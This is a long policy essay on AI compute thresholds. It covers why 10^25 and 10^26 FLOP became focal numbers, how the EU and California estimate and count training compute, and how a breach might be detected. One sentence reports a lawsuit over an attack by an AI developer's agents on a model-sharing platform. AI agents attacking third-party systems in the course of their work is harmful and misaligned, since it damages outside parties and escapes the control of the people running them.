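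A company that would rather not comply is not trying to match anyone's answer. Suppose the duties cost it an amount C, and ignoring them brings a fine F with probability p. If the company cares only about money, it will comply when C is less than p × F and ignore the law when C is greater, whatever the regulator expects. In this simple model, making the threshold more conspicuous affects the company's decision only if it changes p.

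A focal point can select among several equilibria but cannot create one. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, illustrates this with the prisoners' dilemma. Each player does better by acting aggressively whatever the other does, so the game has only one equilibrium and neither player can trust a suggestion to be friendly. McAdams and Nadler accept the same limit on their theory. They write that a dispute contains no element of coordination if one side values the prize highly enough compared with what it would lose in a fight.

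Developers and regulators again have some reason to coordinate when a legal fight would be expensive for both. Suppose a developer estimates that its training run used 9.8 × 10^24 operations, while the regulator estimates 1.03 × 10^25. The developer wants to stay outside the law and the regulator wants to bring it in, but both may prefer losing the argument to years of litigation. This is a Hawk/Dove game, and a clear public rule can affect which side expects the other to give way. The rule adds to the effect of the penalties, which still have to make a legal fight unattractive to the company.

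### Resisting a series of small increases

Roundness matters most when people who want to keep a threshold face repeated requests to raise it slightly. In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, Alexander illustrates the danger with an imaginary Gandhi, who is offered $1 million to take a pill that makes him 1% less reluctant to commit murder. He accepts, since he will still be almost completely peaceful and can give the money to charity. He then gets the same offer again. He might sensibly plan to stop after five pills, but those five will have changed him by the time he decides about the sixth. If each version of him is content to become 5% more murderous, he ends up a killer, which the original Gandhi would have refused to become for any amount of money.

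Alexander's remedy is to commit to a stopping place before taking the first pill. Gandhi could give his most valuable possessions to a friend, with instructions to destroy them if he takes more than five pills. Only the commitment distinguishes five pills from six. Alexander calls such a line a Schelling fence.

Another of his examples involves many people instead of one person changing over time. A country has 51 small religions, each with 1% of the population, and the remaining 49% are atheists who would like to ban them all. Each religion's followers may welcome a ban on a rival, but every ban removes a group that would have voted against the next one. After a few bans, the atheists can outvote the remaining believers. The believers would do better to defend every religion, including those they dislike. In a real country with millions of opinions, they could not negotiate such an alliance,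 so they would need a line that everyone could identify without discussion.

Supporters of a compute threshold are in a similar position. Some would prefer 5 × 10^24 and others 2 × 10^25, and each could accept a small change. If they argue over the best figure whenever a company asks for an increase, they will often be divided. They can defend 10^25 together because it is already in the law and no figure slightly above it is easier to justify. An unround number in the same statute would also have the advantage of being the status quo, but its defenders would find it harder to argue against rounding it.

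This defence requires a commitment as well as a conspicuous number, and the AI Act's commitment is weak. The recital calls 10^25 an "initial threshold", and the Commission has said that it may update the figure. Nothing in the Act works like the friend who will destroy Gandhi's possessions if he breaks his commitment. This flexibility is reasonable because the right number may change, but it also gives companies a reason to ask for a higher one.

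*Schelling Fences versus Marginal Thinking*, a 2019 follow-up to Alexander's essay, raises a different doubt, because it recommends fences for commitments people make to themselves and treats rules for other people as ordinary rules, which depend on formal structures. A legislature needs a fence to restrain its own willingness to make exceptions, as well as inspections and penalties to restrain companies. The follow-up also advises placing fences on inputs a person controls rather than on measured results. Training compute meets this criterion because a developer decides how much to use but can only discover the model's capabilities afterwards. However, compute fits poorly with the follow-up's view that fences suit stable conditions better than volatile ones.

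A legislature that gives up 10^25 FLOP has no equally obvious place to stop until 10^26, which gives defenders of 10^25 a fairly strong argument for staying there. But if they lose, moving to the next obvious number would exempt training runs up to ten times as large. Drafters can choose a number in between, as California's did when they set SB 1047's threshold for fine-tuning at 3 × 10^25, close to the logarithmic midpoint of about 3.16 × 10^25. That figure is easy to dispute, though, because 2 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 look just as reasonable.

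Giving up one line does not always lead to giving up more. Alexander himself points out that several European countries have banned Holocaust denial for years without going on to ban unpopular opinions in general. He supposes that tradition has made the exception a new stopping point. A threshold at 3 × 10^25 FLOP might also become one if it lasted long enough, but it would have to survive its first few years with little of the advantage that a round number has.

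### How much depends on the unit

Different thresholds would have looked round in other units or number bases. The table converts both legal thresholds into three such alternatives, and the last row uses Clark's assumptions about the H100.

| Measure | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations | Nearby round figures, in operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powers of two | 2^83.05 | 2^86.37 | 2^83 is 9.7 × 10^24; 2^86 is 7.7 × 10^25 |
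| PetaFLOP/s-days | 115,741 | 1,157,407 | 100,000 is 8.6 × 10^24; 1,000,000 is 8.6 × 10^25 |
| H100 chip-hours | about 3.5 million | about 34.7 million | 1 million is 2.9 × 10^24; 10 million is 2.9 × 10^25 |

If the negotiators in Brussels had counted in petaFLOP/s-days, they might have chosen 100,000. This would have lowered the threshold by about 14%, which is small compared with the uncertainty in outside estimates of training compute. Counting in H100 chip-hours would have made a real difference, because a limit of 10 million is about 2.9 × 10^25 operations, which is above the usual estimate for GPT-4, and a limit of 1 million is less than a third of the actual threshold. A negotiator who wanted to cover GPT-4 without setting the limit far below its training compute would have had no convenient power of ten to propose.

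The lack of a stopping point between 10^25 and 10^26 also comes from counting in base ten. Someone who thought in powers of two would find three between them, at 2^84, 2^85 and 2^86. In metric prefixes, which go up in thousands, 10^24 (one yottaFLOP) and 10^27 (one ronnaFLOP) would be rounder than either legal threshold.

10^25 can still work as a focal point. Schelling observes that ordinary people lost in a circular area may go to its centre to find each other, but that only someone trained in mathematics would expect to meet a partner at the centre of gravity of an irregular area. Whether a point stands out depends on the audience, and 10^25 stands out because, for now, a legislature can rely on an audience that counts operations in powers of ten.

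### How the numbers spread

By September 2024, Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, could write that 10^26 had "emerged as a standard for additional scrutiny". This was generous. Belfield's examples of laws and proposals using compute in this way include the EU AI Act, whose threshold is ten times lower. But several governments did go on to use 10^26:

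- The AI Diffusion Framework, a US export-control rule issued in January 2025, restricted exports of the parameters of certain closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Commerce Department announced that May that it would rescind the rule.
- New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, a law on frontier AI safety, in June 2025. That version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million.
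- South Korea's decree implementing its AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, uses 10^26 operations in deciding which AI systems owe safety duties.

Proposals for international treaties are more varied. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) tabulates eight, four of which set limits on total training compute. Al Ramiah and colleagues would prohibit training above 10^25 operations. Aguirre would prohibit it above 10^27 and require a licence from 10^25, as would Miotti and colleagues. Scher and colleagues would prohibit it above 10^24 and monitor it from 10^22. All these limits are powers of ten, but they span five orders of magnitude, and none is 10^26.

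The proposed thresholds follow much the same pattern as the answers in Schelling's money test, where nearly everybody wrote a power of ten but few wrote the same one. The comparison is loose, because the proposals have different aims and were not meant to match each other. Still, it suggests that people choose a power of ten because it is round, and choose which power for some other reason.

The reasons given in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* fit this division. The paper is by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence until it can be done safely. It defends a prohibition threshold of 10^24 FLOP and a monitoring threshold of 10^22. MIRI argues that nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system would need, so the prohibition should start well below the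 most advanced models. It also wants the monitoring threshold to be high enough that hobbyists do not cross it by accident. The argument for a low prohibition threshold does not favor 10^24 over 2 × 10^24, which is also below MIRI's estimate of 4 × 10^24 for DeepSeek-R1, a near-frontier model. MIRI calls the thresholds a "current best guess".

An exception in the same proposal supports the point about units. Its threshold for monitoring hardware is 16 H100 chips, which together perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second at their rated speed. That speed is not a round number, but 16 is a natural number for people counting chips because manufacturers commonly sell H100s in servers of eight.

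Imitation explains the spread of 10^26 among actual laws better than roundness does. If legislators had only wanted a conspicuous number, some should have chosen 10^25 or 10^27, as the treaty proposals did. Legislators also copied details that have nothing to do with how conspicuous the number is. New York's bill repeated SB 1047's combination of 10^26 operations and $100 million, just as SB 1047 had repeated the executive order's wording. A drafter who copies whole clauses from an earlier text will copy its number too, and would probably have copied 1.3 × 10^26 as well.

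Imitation and focal points are compatible in Schelling's account, because he counts precedent among the things that make an outcome conspicuous. He says its influence on negotiators greatly exceeds its logical importance. For example, a number of oil-royalty agreements in the Middle East quickly converged on an even split after the Second World War. But a legislator may copy a number because other governments and companies will recognise it, or simply because copying saves work. Only the first is coordination, though the text of the law would be the same in either case.

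By the time New York and South Korea used 10^26, it no longer matched a US federal reporting duty, and at least one existing model had reached it. It remained useful mainly because people in the field already knew it. This timing is only slight evidence of coordination, because drafters working from an old template would have used the same number. A better test would be whether a government whose own technical estimate pointed to, say, 4 × 10^25 published that figure or rounded it to match its neighbours.

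## Measuring which side of the line a model falls on

A developer has to compare an exact legal threshold with an estimate of the compute its model used. Even with complete records, it can only approximate the total, because drivers, compilers and the chips' instruction sets all affect the count, as Erben, Negele and colleagues point out in their study for the Joint Research Centre. They also found no standard method that works across different kinds of model. The estimate depends partly on which operations the developer includes.

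### Two ways to estimate training compute

A developer can start from its hardware. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), published two weeks before the AI Act's duties for these models began to apply, give this formula:

C = N × L × H × U

Training compute is the number of chips multiplied by the time they ran in seconds, each chip's peak speed in operations per second, and the average share of that speed they achieved. In one of the European Commission's examples, a developer trained an image generator for 200,000 chip-hours on A100s. At a peak speed of 300 trillion operations per second and 50% utilisation, this comes to 200,000 × 3,600 × (3 × 10^14) × 0.5, or about 10^23 operations.

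Utilisation is often the hardest input for an outsider to estimate. Erben and colleagues give a typical range of 20% to 60% for language models, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for other calculations to finish. Suppose a company runs 4,000 H100s for 60 days at a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second each. The run uses about 4.1 × 10^24 operations at 20% utilisation and about 1.2 × 10^25 at 60%. Someone who knows only the number of chips and the dates therefore cannot tell whether the model exceeds the European threshold of 10^25.

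The peak speed also depends on the number format. An H100 works about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so an estimate that assumes the wrong format can be off by a factor of two. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision, so switching to 8-bit arithmetic shortens training but doesn't lower the total.

The other method starts from the model's design and needs no information about chips:

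C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. About two of these (one multiplication and one addition) come from the forward pass, in which the model processes the token and makes a prediction. About four come from the backward pass, in which the training software works out how to adjust each parameter.

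P should include only the parameters that are active for each token. In a dense model, all of them are active. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only some of its parts, so a model with 600 billion parameters might use 40 billion for each token. Using all 600 billion in the formula would overstate its training compute fifteenfold.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model with 405 billion parameters. Erben and colleagues' simple estimate for it implies about 15.6 trillion training tokens:

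6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

This leaves out some of the computation for attention, the mechanism that relates each token to the others in a passage. Attention takes more computation as passages get longer. Meta used passages of about 8,000 tokens for most of the training and 131,000 tokens for about 5% of it. A detailed calculation that includes all of attention's computation gives 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6% more. By either figure, training the model took about four times the European threshold and 40% of the American one.

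The two methods usually agree less closely than that. Across 23 models whose developers had published enough information to use both, Erben and colleagues found that the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They also cite earlier work in which the methods differed by up to a factor of two when researchers had to guess some of the inputs. An error of that size would not move Llama 3.1 405B across either threshold.

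For a model near a threshold, the choice of method for measuring compute could determine which side it falls on. Suppose one method gives 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP and the other gives 1.4 times as much, 1.19 × 10^25. Erben and colleagues recommend that developers report both figures and that regulators use an average. The main text of their study specifies the geometric mean and an annex specifies the harmonic mean, but nothing about the model's dangers favours either. In this example, the geometric mean is about 1.006 × 10^25, just above the European threshold, and the harmonic mean is about 9.92 × 10^24, just below it.

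### The Commission's 30% margin

The European Commission did not require either average. Developers may use any method if, in their best judgement, the estimate is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. They must document their assumptions and round the estimate to two significant figures when they notify the Commission. The margin allows for the difficulty of estimating compute before training has finished. The Commission expects developers to make a first estimate before the main training run begins and, if the result is below 10^25 FLOP, to keep monitoring the total for as long as the model exists.

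A developer might estimate its model's training compute at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the 10^25 threshold. If that estimate is off by up to 30% in either direction, the actual figure could be anywhere from about 6.9 × 10^24 to 1.29 × 10^25 FLOP. The estimate can therefore meet the Commission's standard of accuracy even if the model used 29% more compute than the threshold.

The same margin can also put a model's estimate above the threshold when its true total is below it. A developer that reports 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP may have used as little as 9.8 × 10^24. Any estimate between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.43 × 10^25, a range whose top is almost twice its bottom, is compatible with a true total on either side of 10^25.

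The 30% margin excuses honest errors but does not raise the legal threshold to 1.3 × 10^25. A model that used 1.29 × 10^25 operations exceeds the threshold in Article 51, even if its developer carefully estimated 9.9 × 10^24. A developer whose best estimate is 1.1 × 10^25 cannot subtract 30% and report less, although one that wants to stay under the threshold could exploit the leeway. The guidelines describe how the Commission will enforce the Act, but they do not bind the courts, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

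### What counts as training

Neither formula specifies which computations to count. The European Commission's general rule, based on the broad wording of Recital 111, is that developers should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. The total excludes compute that a released model uses to answer users' questions.

Pre-training and fine-tuning clearly count, because they change the model's parameters. Generating synthetic training data with AI models also counts if the public cannot access the data. This includes data the developer discards: if it generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must include the compute for all 100, because it needed all of them to find the ten. A developer that merges several models' parameters, or starts training from an existing model's parameters, must include the compute that produced them.

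The Commission lets developers leave out:

- the generation of synthetic data that is publicly available, since nobody may be able to distinguish it from other public data;
- evaluations and red-teaming, which diagnose a model without improving it;
- failed experiments and exploratory research, which help only through what people learn from them;
- the training of a parent model used in distillation, where developers train a new model on a stronger model's outputs;
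- the training of auxiliary models, such as a reward model that scores answers during reinforcement learning;
- repeated calculations that developers use to save memory.

These rules apply to the 10^25 threshold. The Commission also uses 10^23 operations as an indicative threshold for whether a model is general-purpose. For models without systemic risk, it counts only the compute that directly contributes to parameter updates, so a model can have two training totals under the guidelines.

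Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) would draw up the list differently. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, they argue for counting all the resources a developer uses in developing the final system, except for work that only reduces risks to society. They would generally exempt open resources that the developer obtained for free. But they suggest still counting resources that the developer itself released recently, for example in the previous six months, because otherwise it could publish a half-finished model and then leave that work out of its total.

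| Activity | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating private synthetic data | Count, including discarded samples | Leave out if other models could reuse the data | Count |
| Training the parent model for distillation | Leave out | Leave out | Count |
| Discarded training branches | Leave out | Leave out | Count |
| Fine-tuning a model to refuse criminal requests | Count, as it updates parameters | Count | Leave out if it adds no capabilities |
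| Building on another developer's open model | Count the original training | Count only the largest model used | Usually leave out |

A distilled model's total can depend heavily on whether it includes the compute used to train the parent model. Suppose a company trains a parent model with 3 × 10^25 operations, uses 10^24 more to generate private training material with it, and trains a smaller model on that material with 6 × 10^24. Under the Commission's rules, the smaller model's total is 7 × 10^24, which is below the European threshold of 10^25. Under Casper and colleagues' approach, which also counts the parent's training, the total is 3.7 × 10^25. They report that the Commission's draft guidelines had counted parent models too, so this model could have been above the threshold under the draft and below it under the final version.

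Casper and colleagues give a real example of the same problem. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, made its V3 model partly by distilling its more powerful R1 model. The widely quoted $6 million cost of V3 excludes R1's training, which makes the whole project look much cheaper than it was.

Merging models can have an even larger effect. Erben and colleagues consider a developer who combines ten models, each trained with 10^25 operations, into a single mixture-of-experts model. They recommend counting only the largest component, which gives 10^25, reasoning that such a combination draws on abilities its parts already have and does not necessarily create new ones. The Commission's guidelines require counting the compute behind all the combined parameters, which gives 10^26. This tenfold difference is as large as the gap between the European and American thresholds.

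AlphaGo Zero, a system that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used far more compute to generate its training data than to train on it. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to search for each move and about 10^11 to train on it, so leaving out the search would have reduced its total by a factor of more than 500. Erben and colleagues would include the search because its results depended on the state of the model at the time. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models would not cover AlphaGo Zero, which could only play Go, but language-model developers also use self-play.

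Fine-tuning has usually taken much less compute than pre-training. Erben and colleagues estimate that supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of good answers, added only about 1% to Llama 3.1 405B's pre-training compute. But training after the pre-training stage made up roughly 20% of DeepSeek-R1's total, so a rule that excluded it would have affected R1's count much more than Llama's.

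### Changes made by another company

Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the legal provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. A modified model above that threshold is also a systemic-risk model if the original was, and the company must then notify the European Commission. The Commission says most fine-tuning will fall below that threshold.

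The European Commission chose a fraction because training a larger model on the same amount of extra data takes more compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third of the original total is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, enough to train it on another 5.2 trillion tokens. California's vetoed bill, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, instead set a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations for fine-tuning. That is 30% of the original compute for a model trained with 10^26 operations, and 3% for one trained with 10^27.

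If a company neither knows nor can estimate how much compute the original developer used, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant legal threshold. This is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a systemic-risk model and about 3.3 × 10^22 for any other general-purpose model. The fallback can be much stricter than the ordinary rule. For an original model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations, the ordinary limit is 3 × 10^24, about ninety times the fallback of 3.3 × 10^22. Companies therefore have a strong reason to find out the original figure, and original developers can easily help their customers by publishing it.

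The one-third rule also means that the same training can have different legal effects depending on who does it. If a developer trains a model with 8 × 10^24 operations and later adds another 2.5 × 10^24, both amounts count toward the same model, and the total of 1.05 × 10^25 exceeds the threshold. If an unrelated company does the additional training instead, its modification is only 31% of the original total, so it does not normally become the provider, even though the resulting parameters could be identical. The Commission calls the one-third rule an indicative criterion, which leaves it some room to treat such a case differently, and it can still designate a model as a systemic risk.

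### California's shorter rule

California's SB 53 (State of California, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) also counts the computation a developer later uses for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. If a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and later adds 1.5 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning, the total of 1.05 × 10^26 makes it a frontier model under the law, even though neither stage exceeds 10^26 alone.

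The law gives much less detail than the EU guidelines on how to calculate these figures. It has no estimation formula, error margin or list of excluded activities, and it doesn't mention synthetic data or distillation. A developer could argue that generating data is separate from training, and an official could reply that the developer used that computing power to train the model.

SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained a frontier model, or started to, and has used or intends to use enough computing power to meet the 10^26 test. On the most natural reading, a company that uses 10^24 operations to fine-tune somebody else's 10^26 model is not a frontier developer, because it did not supply most of the compute. California thus has no equivalent of the one-third rule, and an outside company could make a fairly large change to a model without taking on the original developer's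 duties.

California requires its Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how complicated the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Counting every upstream activity would make the test complicated. Counting only the final training run would be simpler, but would miss the parent model in the distillation example.

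### From "how much" to "of what"

A statutory threshold sets how much compute is too much for legal purposes, but it doesn't settle which compute counts toward the total, and some cases are borderline. Suppose a developer trains several small trial models to choose its methods, then discards them. The trials don't count under the Commission's rules. If the developer keeps the text they generated and trains the final model on it privately, the compute used to generate that text does count. It is less clear whether the trials count if the developer keeps only their scores and uses them to decide which documents to remove from its training data, or if a program uses the scores to select documents automatically, without human review.

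Compute that counts toward a model's total is hard to separate from compute that doesn't, because each case differs only slightly from the next. The European Commission excludes compute that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans", which leaves unclear whether compute counts when an AI system runs the experiments and applies the lesson itself. Casper and colleagues accept that some ambiguity is inevitable, because companies never completely separate general research from work on a particular model. They propose an itemised report in which the developer explains each estimate and justifies each exemption, so that a regulator can at least see what the developer counted.

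This kind of vagueness is easier to manage than the original kind because a regulator can settle it with a rule. It can decide that discarded samples count and failed experiments do not, and developers can then all apply that rule, whereas thinking harder about the words won't reveal the right threshold. Accountants make similar decisions about which costs belong to a product. A rule can still be a bad one, even if everyone calculates the same total, if it leaves out most of the computation that made a model capable. The rules also need frequent revision. Erben and colleagues warn that writing one for every technique is impractical when new techniques can appear within a year.

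Measurement uncertainty hardly matters for most models, because training compute varies by many orders of magnitude and no plausible error would bring a small model, such as a student's spam filter, near 10^25. At the recent growth rate of fourfold per year, a 30% error is equivalent to about two months of growth, and a factor-of-two error is equivalent to six months. If models were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 10^24 and 10^26, about 13% would have estimates so close to 10^25 that they could fall on either side of it within the Commission's error margin.

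Disagreements about what to count are more serious because they can change a model's total much more. The total changes by a factor of five in the distillation example and by a factor of ten for the merged model, so even a model well away from the threshold can end up on the other side. Measuring chips and tokens more accurately would not help in either case. The regulator has to specify what belongs in the total before the developer calculates it.

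## What a fixed number does for enforcement

The best argument for a numerical threshold is that a developer knows far more about its next model than officials do. Suppose a developer has settled what to count and expects its next model to use 1.4 × 10^25 operations. It knows what data it has collected, how its last model performed and what it hopes the new one will do. Officials know almost none of this, and the model does not exist yet. With a number in the law, officials can ask about the planned model without first proving that it will be dangerous, and the developer has to come forward because of a figure it has already estimated.

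Heim and Koessler compare compute with other possible triggers. Risk estimates and capability tests would track danger more closely, but they are much harder to carry out, and nobody can test a model before training it. User numbers are known only after release. A developer knows its compute, at least roughly, when it reserves the chips. Heim and Koessler want a threshold mainly to help regulators see the risks and to make companies spend enough on understanding them. They would also accept precautionary safety measures at the threshold, provided developers can drop any that prove unnecessary.

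### When a precise rule is cheaper

Kaplow's finding that rules cost more to create and standards more to apply offers a way to check whether a rule is worth its price. Suppose a rule costs an extra amount D to design and saves an amount s each time somebody applies it. If people apply it n times, the rule is cheaper overall when:

n × s > D

Speed limits pass this test easily because drivers apply them constantly. Kaplow concludes that rules work better when conduct is frequent and similar, and standards when it is rare and varied. Very large training runs are rare, so a standard might look better for AI on frequency alone.

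Compute thresholds pass mainly because s is large. To apply a standard such as "capable of causing serious harm", somebody has to test each model, and *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the pool of independent evaluators qualified to assess frontier models as very thin. Estimating compute takes a few records and some multiplication. Companies also use the rule more often than the number of giant models suggests, because every company planning a fairly large run has to check whether it is covered.

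D was probably small too, since the drafters seem to have done little research on the exact figures. But a number chosen this way can misclassify more models, and the formula does not include the harm from those errors.

In *Beyond FLOPs*, published in the online digest of Harvard's law and technology journal, the Cravath lawyers Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn accept the case for a rule, agreeing that a qualitative test with several parts would create too much uncertainty and discourage innovation. But they consider compute a poor proxy, since better data or a different architecture can produce a similar model with fewer operations.

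This criticism is fair, but they do not propose a replacement, and the other measures they list would not easily replace compute. Benchmark scores and user numbers come too late. Parameter count is available early, but compute already includes it. A developer's past revenue is also available early, but it describes the company more than the model. Their objection is strongest where the number alone decides whether a model is covered. It is weaker in Europe, where exceeding the threshold only creates a presumption that the developer can contest.

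### From estimate to decision in Brussels

In its guidelines, the European Commission wants a first estimate of training compute before the main pre-training run, reasoning that companies allocate compute well in advance and so can tell whether a model will cross the threshold. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers typically know this one to three weeks before the final pre-training run begins. They propose a first notice once the company has settled its compute allocation, and fuller notices after training and when the model is final, because a notice about an untrained model contains little information about its risks.

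Suppose the developer with the 1.4 × 10^25 plan allocates chips to the training run on 1 March. It must notify the Commission without delay, and by 15 March at the latest. It may argue in the notification that its model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risks. The usual argument would be that the model lacks high-impact capabilities.

At this stage the presumption shifts the burden of proof to the developer. The Commission needs to show only the model's total training compute, and the developer then has to supply evidence that the model does not match the most advanced ones. Without the presumption, the Commission would have to prove that it does, using technical methods that the Act leaves for later legislation. The developer's evidence should include benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training is unfinished. The guidelines also strongly advise developers to describe the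 model's architecture, size, data and training techniques. Officials therefore get information they would otherwise have had to request, even if the developer's argument fails.

The developer's arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question, and the developer cannot rely on its own safety measures. If a model could help someone carry out cyberattacks but the developer has trained it to refuse, the Commission still counts it as a systemic-risk model and treats the refusals as part of the developer's compliance.

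Exceeding the threshold triggers the notice, but when the Commission decides what follows, it also considers how far the total exceeds the threshold. A developer at 1.1 × 10^25 should therefore find it easier to avoid classification than one at 6 × 10^25, other things being equal. The Commission compares the model with the most advanced models at the time of notification, so the same model could fail to avoid classification one year and succeed two years later.

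Submitting arguments to the Commission does not suspend the developer's duties. Suppose the training total passes 10^25 FLOP on 10 May and the Commission rules on the arguments on 1 July. The systemic-risk duties apply from 10 May, and they end on 1 July only if the Commission accepts the arguments. The developer must notify again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, and the Commission can reverse it.

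Before a rejection, the developer has a right to see a draft decision, look at the file and respond. The official text on the European Commission's *Article 52* page gives developers two weeks to notify but sets no deadline for the Commission's answer, and a slow decision hurts the developer more than the officials.

### Models below the line

The Commission can also designate a model as a systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a body of independent experts. This lets it cover a model trained with 8 × 10^24 operations that performs as well as the leading models. The Commission then has to justify the designation itself, using criteria in an annex to the Act, and the duties begin only when it informs the developer. After six months, the developer can ask for a reassessment if it has new, detailed reasons.

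The Commission can use a different kind of designation against a developer that crossed 10^25 FLOP and failed to notify. Under that designation, the duties run from the moment of crossing, so failing to notify does not postpone them, at least on paper. The developer may also have to pay a fine.

California's SB 53 has neither procedure. A developer whose general-purpose model used 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP cannot avoid the law by showing that the model is mediocre. The state also cannot use SB 53 against a model that used 9 × 10^25 FLOP, however capable it is.

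| | EU, above 10^25 | EU, below 10^25 | California, at 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to make the case | The developer, to get out | The Commission, to bring the model in | Nobody, once the total and the model's generality are clear |
| When the status begins | When the total crosses the line | When the developer learns of the designation | When the developer starts training a model meant to cross the line |
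| Way out | Arguments sent with the notification | Reassessment after six months | None |

California's version costs less to administer and is easier to predict. Mistakes in its definition last longer because only the legislature can change it. In the statute's findings, the legislature acknowledges that models behind the frontier may pose catastrophic risks and that more legislation may then be necessary.

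California has broader laws for harm that has already happened. In November 2026 the state sued OpenAI over an attack by its AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites unfair-competition and nuisance statutes, which apply regardless of a model's training compute. Such laws work as standards, and a court decides after the event what they required. A compute threshold is more useful before there is an injury to sue over.

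### How anyone would notice a breach

A fixed number makes a breach easier to prove, which raises the expected fine, p × F, that a company weighs against the cost of complying, C. The probability p is the chance that officials notice a breach multiplied by the chance that they can then prove it. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of noticing is 30%. If the Commission had to prove dangerous capabilities, it might succeed half the time, which makes p 15%. If it only has to prove an unreported compute total, it might succeed 90% of the time, which makes p 27%. For a company facing a €300 million fine, the expected fine rises from €45 million to €81 million. Whatever the real figures, a fixed number does less to help officials notice a breach in the first place.

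Erben and colleagues treat reporting too small a total and reporting nothing as separate problems. For a declared run, officials can compare the compute estimate based on chips with the one based on parameters and training tokens. A gap much wider than the usual factor of 1.4 would justify questions. But a developer that understated its chip-hours and its tokens by the same proportion would pass this check.

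The Act also requires documentation of energy consumption, according to the European Commission's answers to common questions, which allows a third check. By Clark's figure, 10^25 operations take about 3.5 million H100 chip-hours. At the chip's rated 700 watts, the chips alone would use about 2.4 gigawatt-hours, and electricity suppliers keep their own records of consumption.

Undeclared runs are harder to find. Cloud companies know how many chips each customer rented and for how long, so they could estimate the size of a run without seeing the model. In 2024 Heim and Koessler counted this kind of outside verification among the main advantages of compute as a regulatory measure. The later study, which Heim co-wrote with Erben, is more cautious. It says it is unclear whether the AI Act provides legal authority to obtain cloud data or to make cloud companies identify their large customers,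 and warns that these companies may resist to protect clients' confidentiality. Developers that train models in their own data centres have no cloud provider that could supply this data.

Officials can also check whether any model they can test performs unusually well for its reported compute. Such a result is a reason to investigate but not proof of dishonesty, because the developer may have trained the model very efficiently rather than underreported its compute.

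Outside researchers such as Epoch AI estimate training compute from what developers publish. An estimate that may be off by a factor of two is accurate enough to show that a model like Grok 3, which is well above both thresholds, crossed them, but not to show whether a model that might have used 9 × 10^24 or 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP crossed the lower one.

Investors face a similar problem under a US Treasury rule in force since January 2025, because they have to work out how many operations another company used to train a model. As Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn explain, the rule bans certain investments in Chinese companies involving AI systems trained with more than 10^25 operations, and requires notice of some investments involving systems trained with more than 10^23.

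Employees may be the best source of information, because they can know about a training run that appears in no public record. The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models, has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, one for complaints about AI systems, and one for companies that build on someone else's model, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Two of the three require complainants to give their names, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*.

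The Office's power to demand evidence depends on who holds it:

| Evidence | Who holds it | Can the AI Office demand it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counts, training dates, parameters and tokens | The developer | Yes, under Article 91 |
| Access to the model for testing, including source code | The developer | Yes, under Article 92, if documents are not enough or the Scientific Panel raises an alert |
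| Records of customers and their chip use | Cloud companies | Unclear, and it may take new law or voluntary cooperation |
| What staff know about unreported runs | Employees | No, but it can receive their reports in confidence |
| Independent estimates of compute | Outside researchers | No, but many are public |

The powers that Christoph describes apply only to companies that provide general-purpose models, not to companies that only rent out chips. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, notes that a provider can be fined just for refusing an information request. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph calculates that 3% would be more than €9 billion for a company like Alphabet.

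These powers do not depend on the 10^25 threshold. The Office can question any provider of a general-purpose model, a category that starts at about 10^23 operations, so it can question a developer that claims 9 × 10^24. However, a developer that releases its model under a free and open-source licence may be exempt from keeping technical documentation for the authorities, but only if the model is below the systemic-risk threshold. A developer that wrongly places an open model just below 10^25 may therefore have no documentation that would reveal the mistake. The Office could still ask questions, but it would need a reason to suspect that particular model.

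The legal power to demand information does not guarantee useful answers either. The California complaint alleges that OpenAI responded to subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

### The first months of European enforcement

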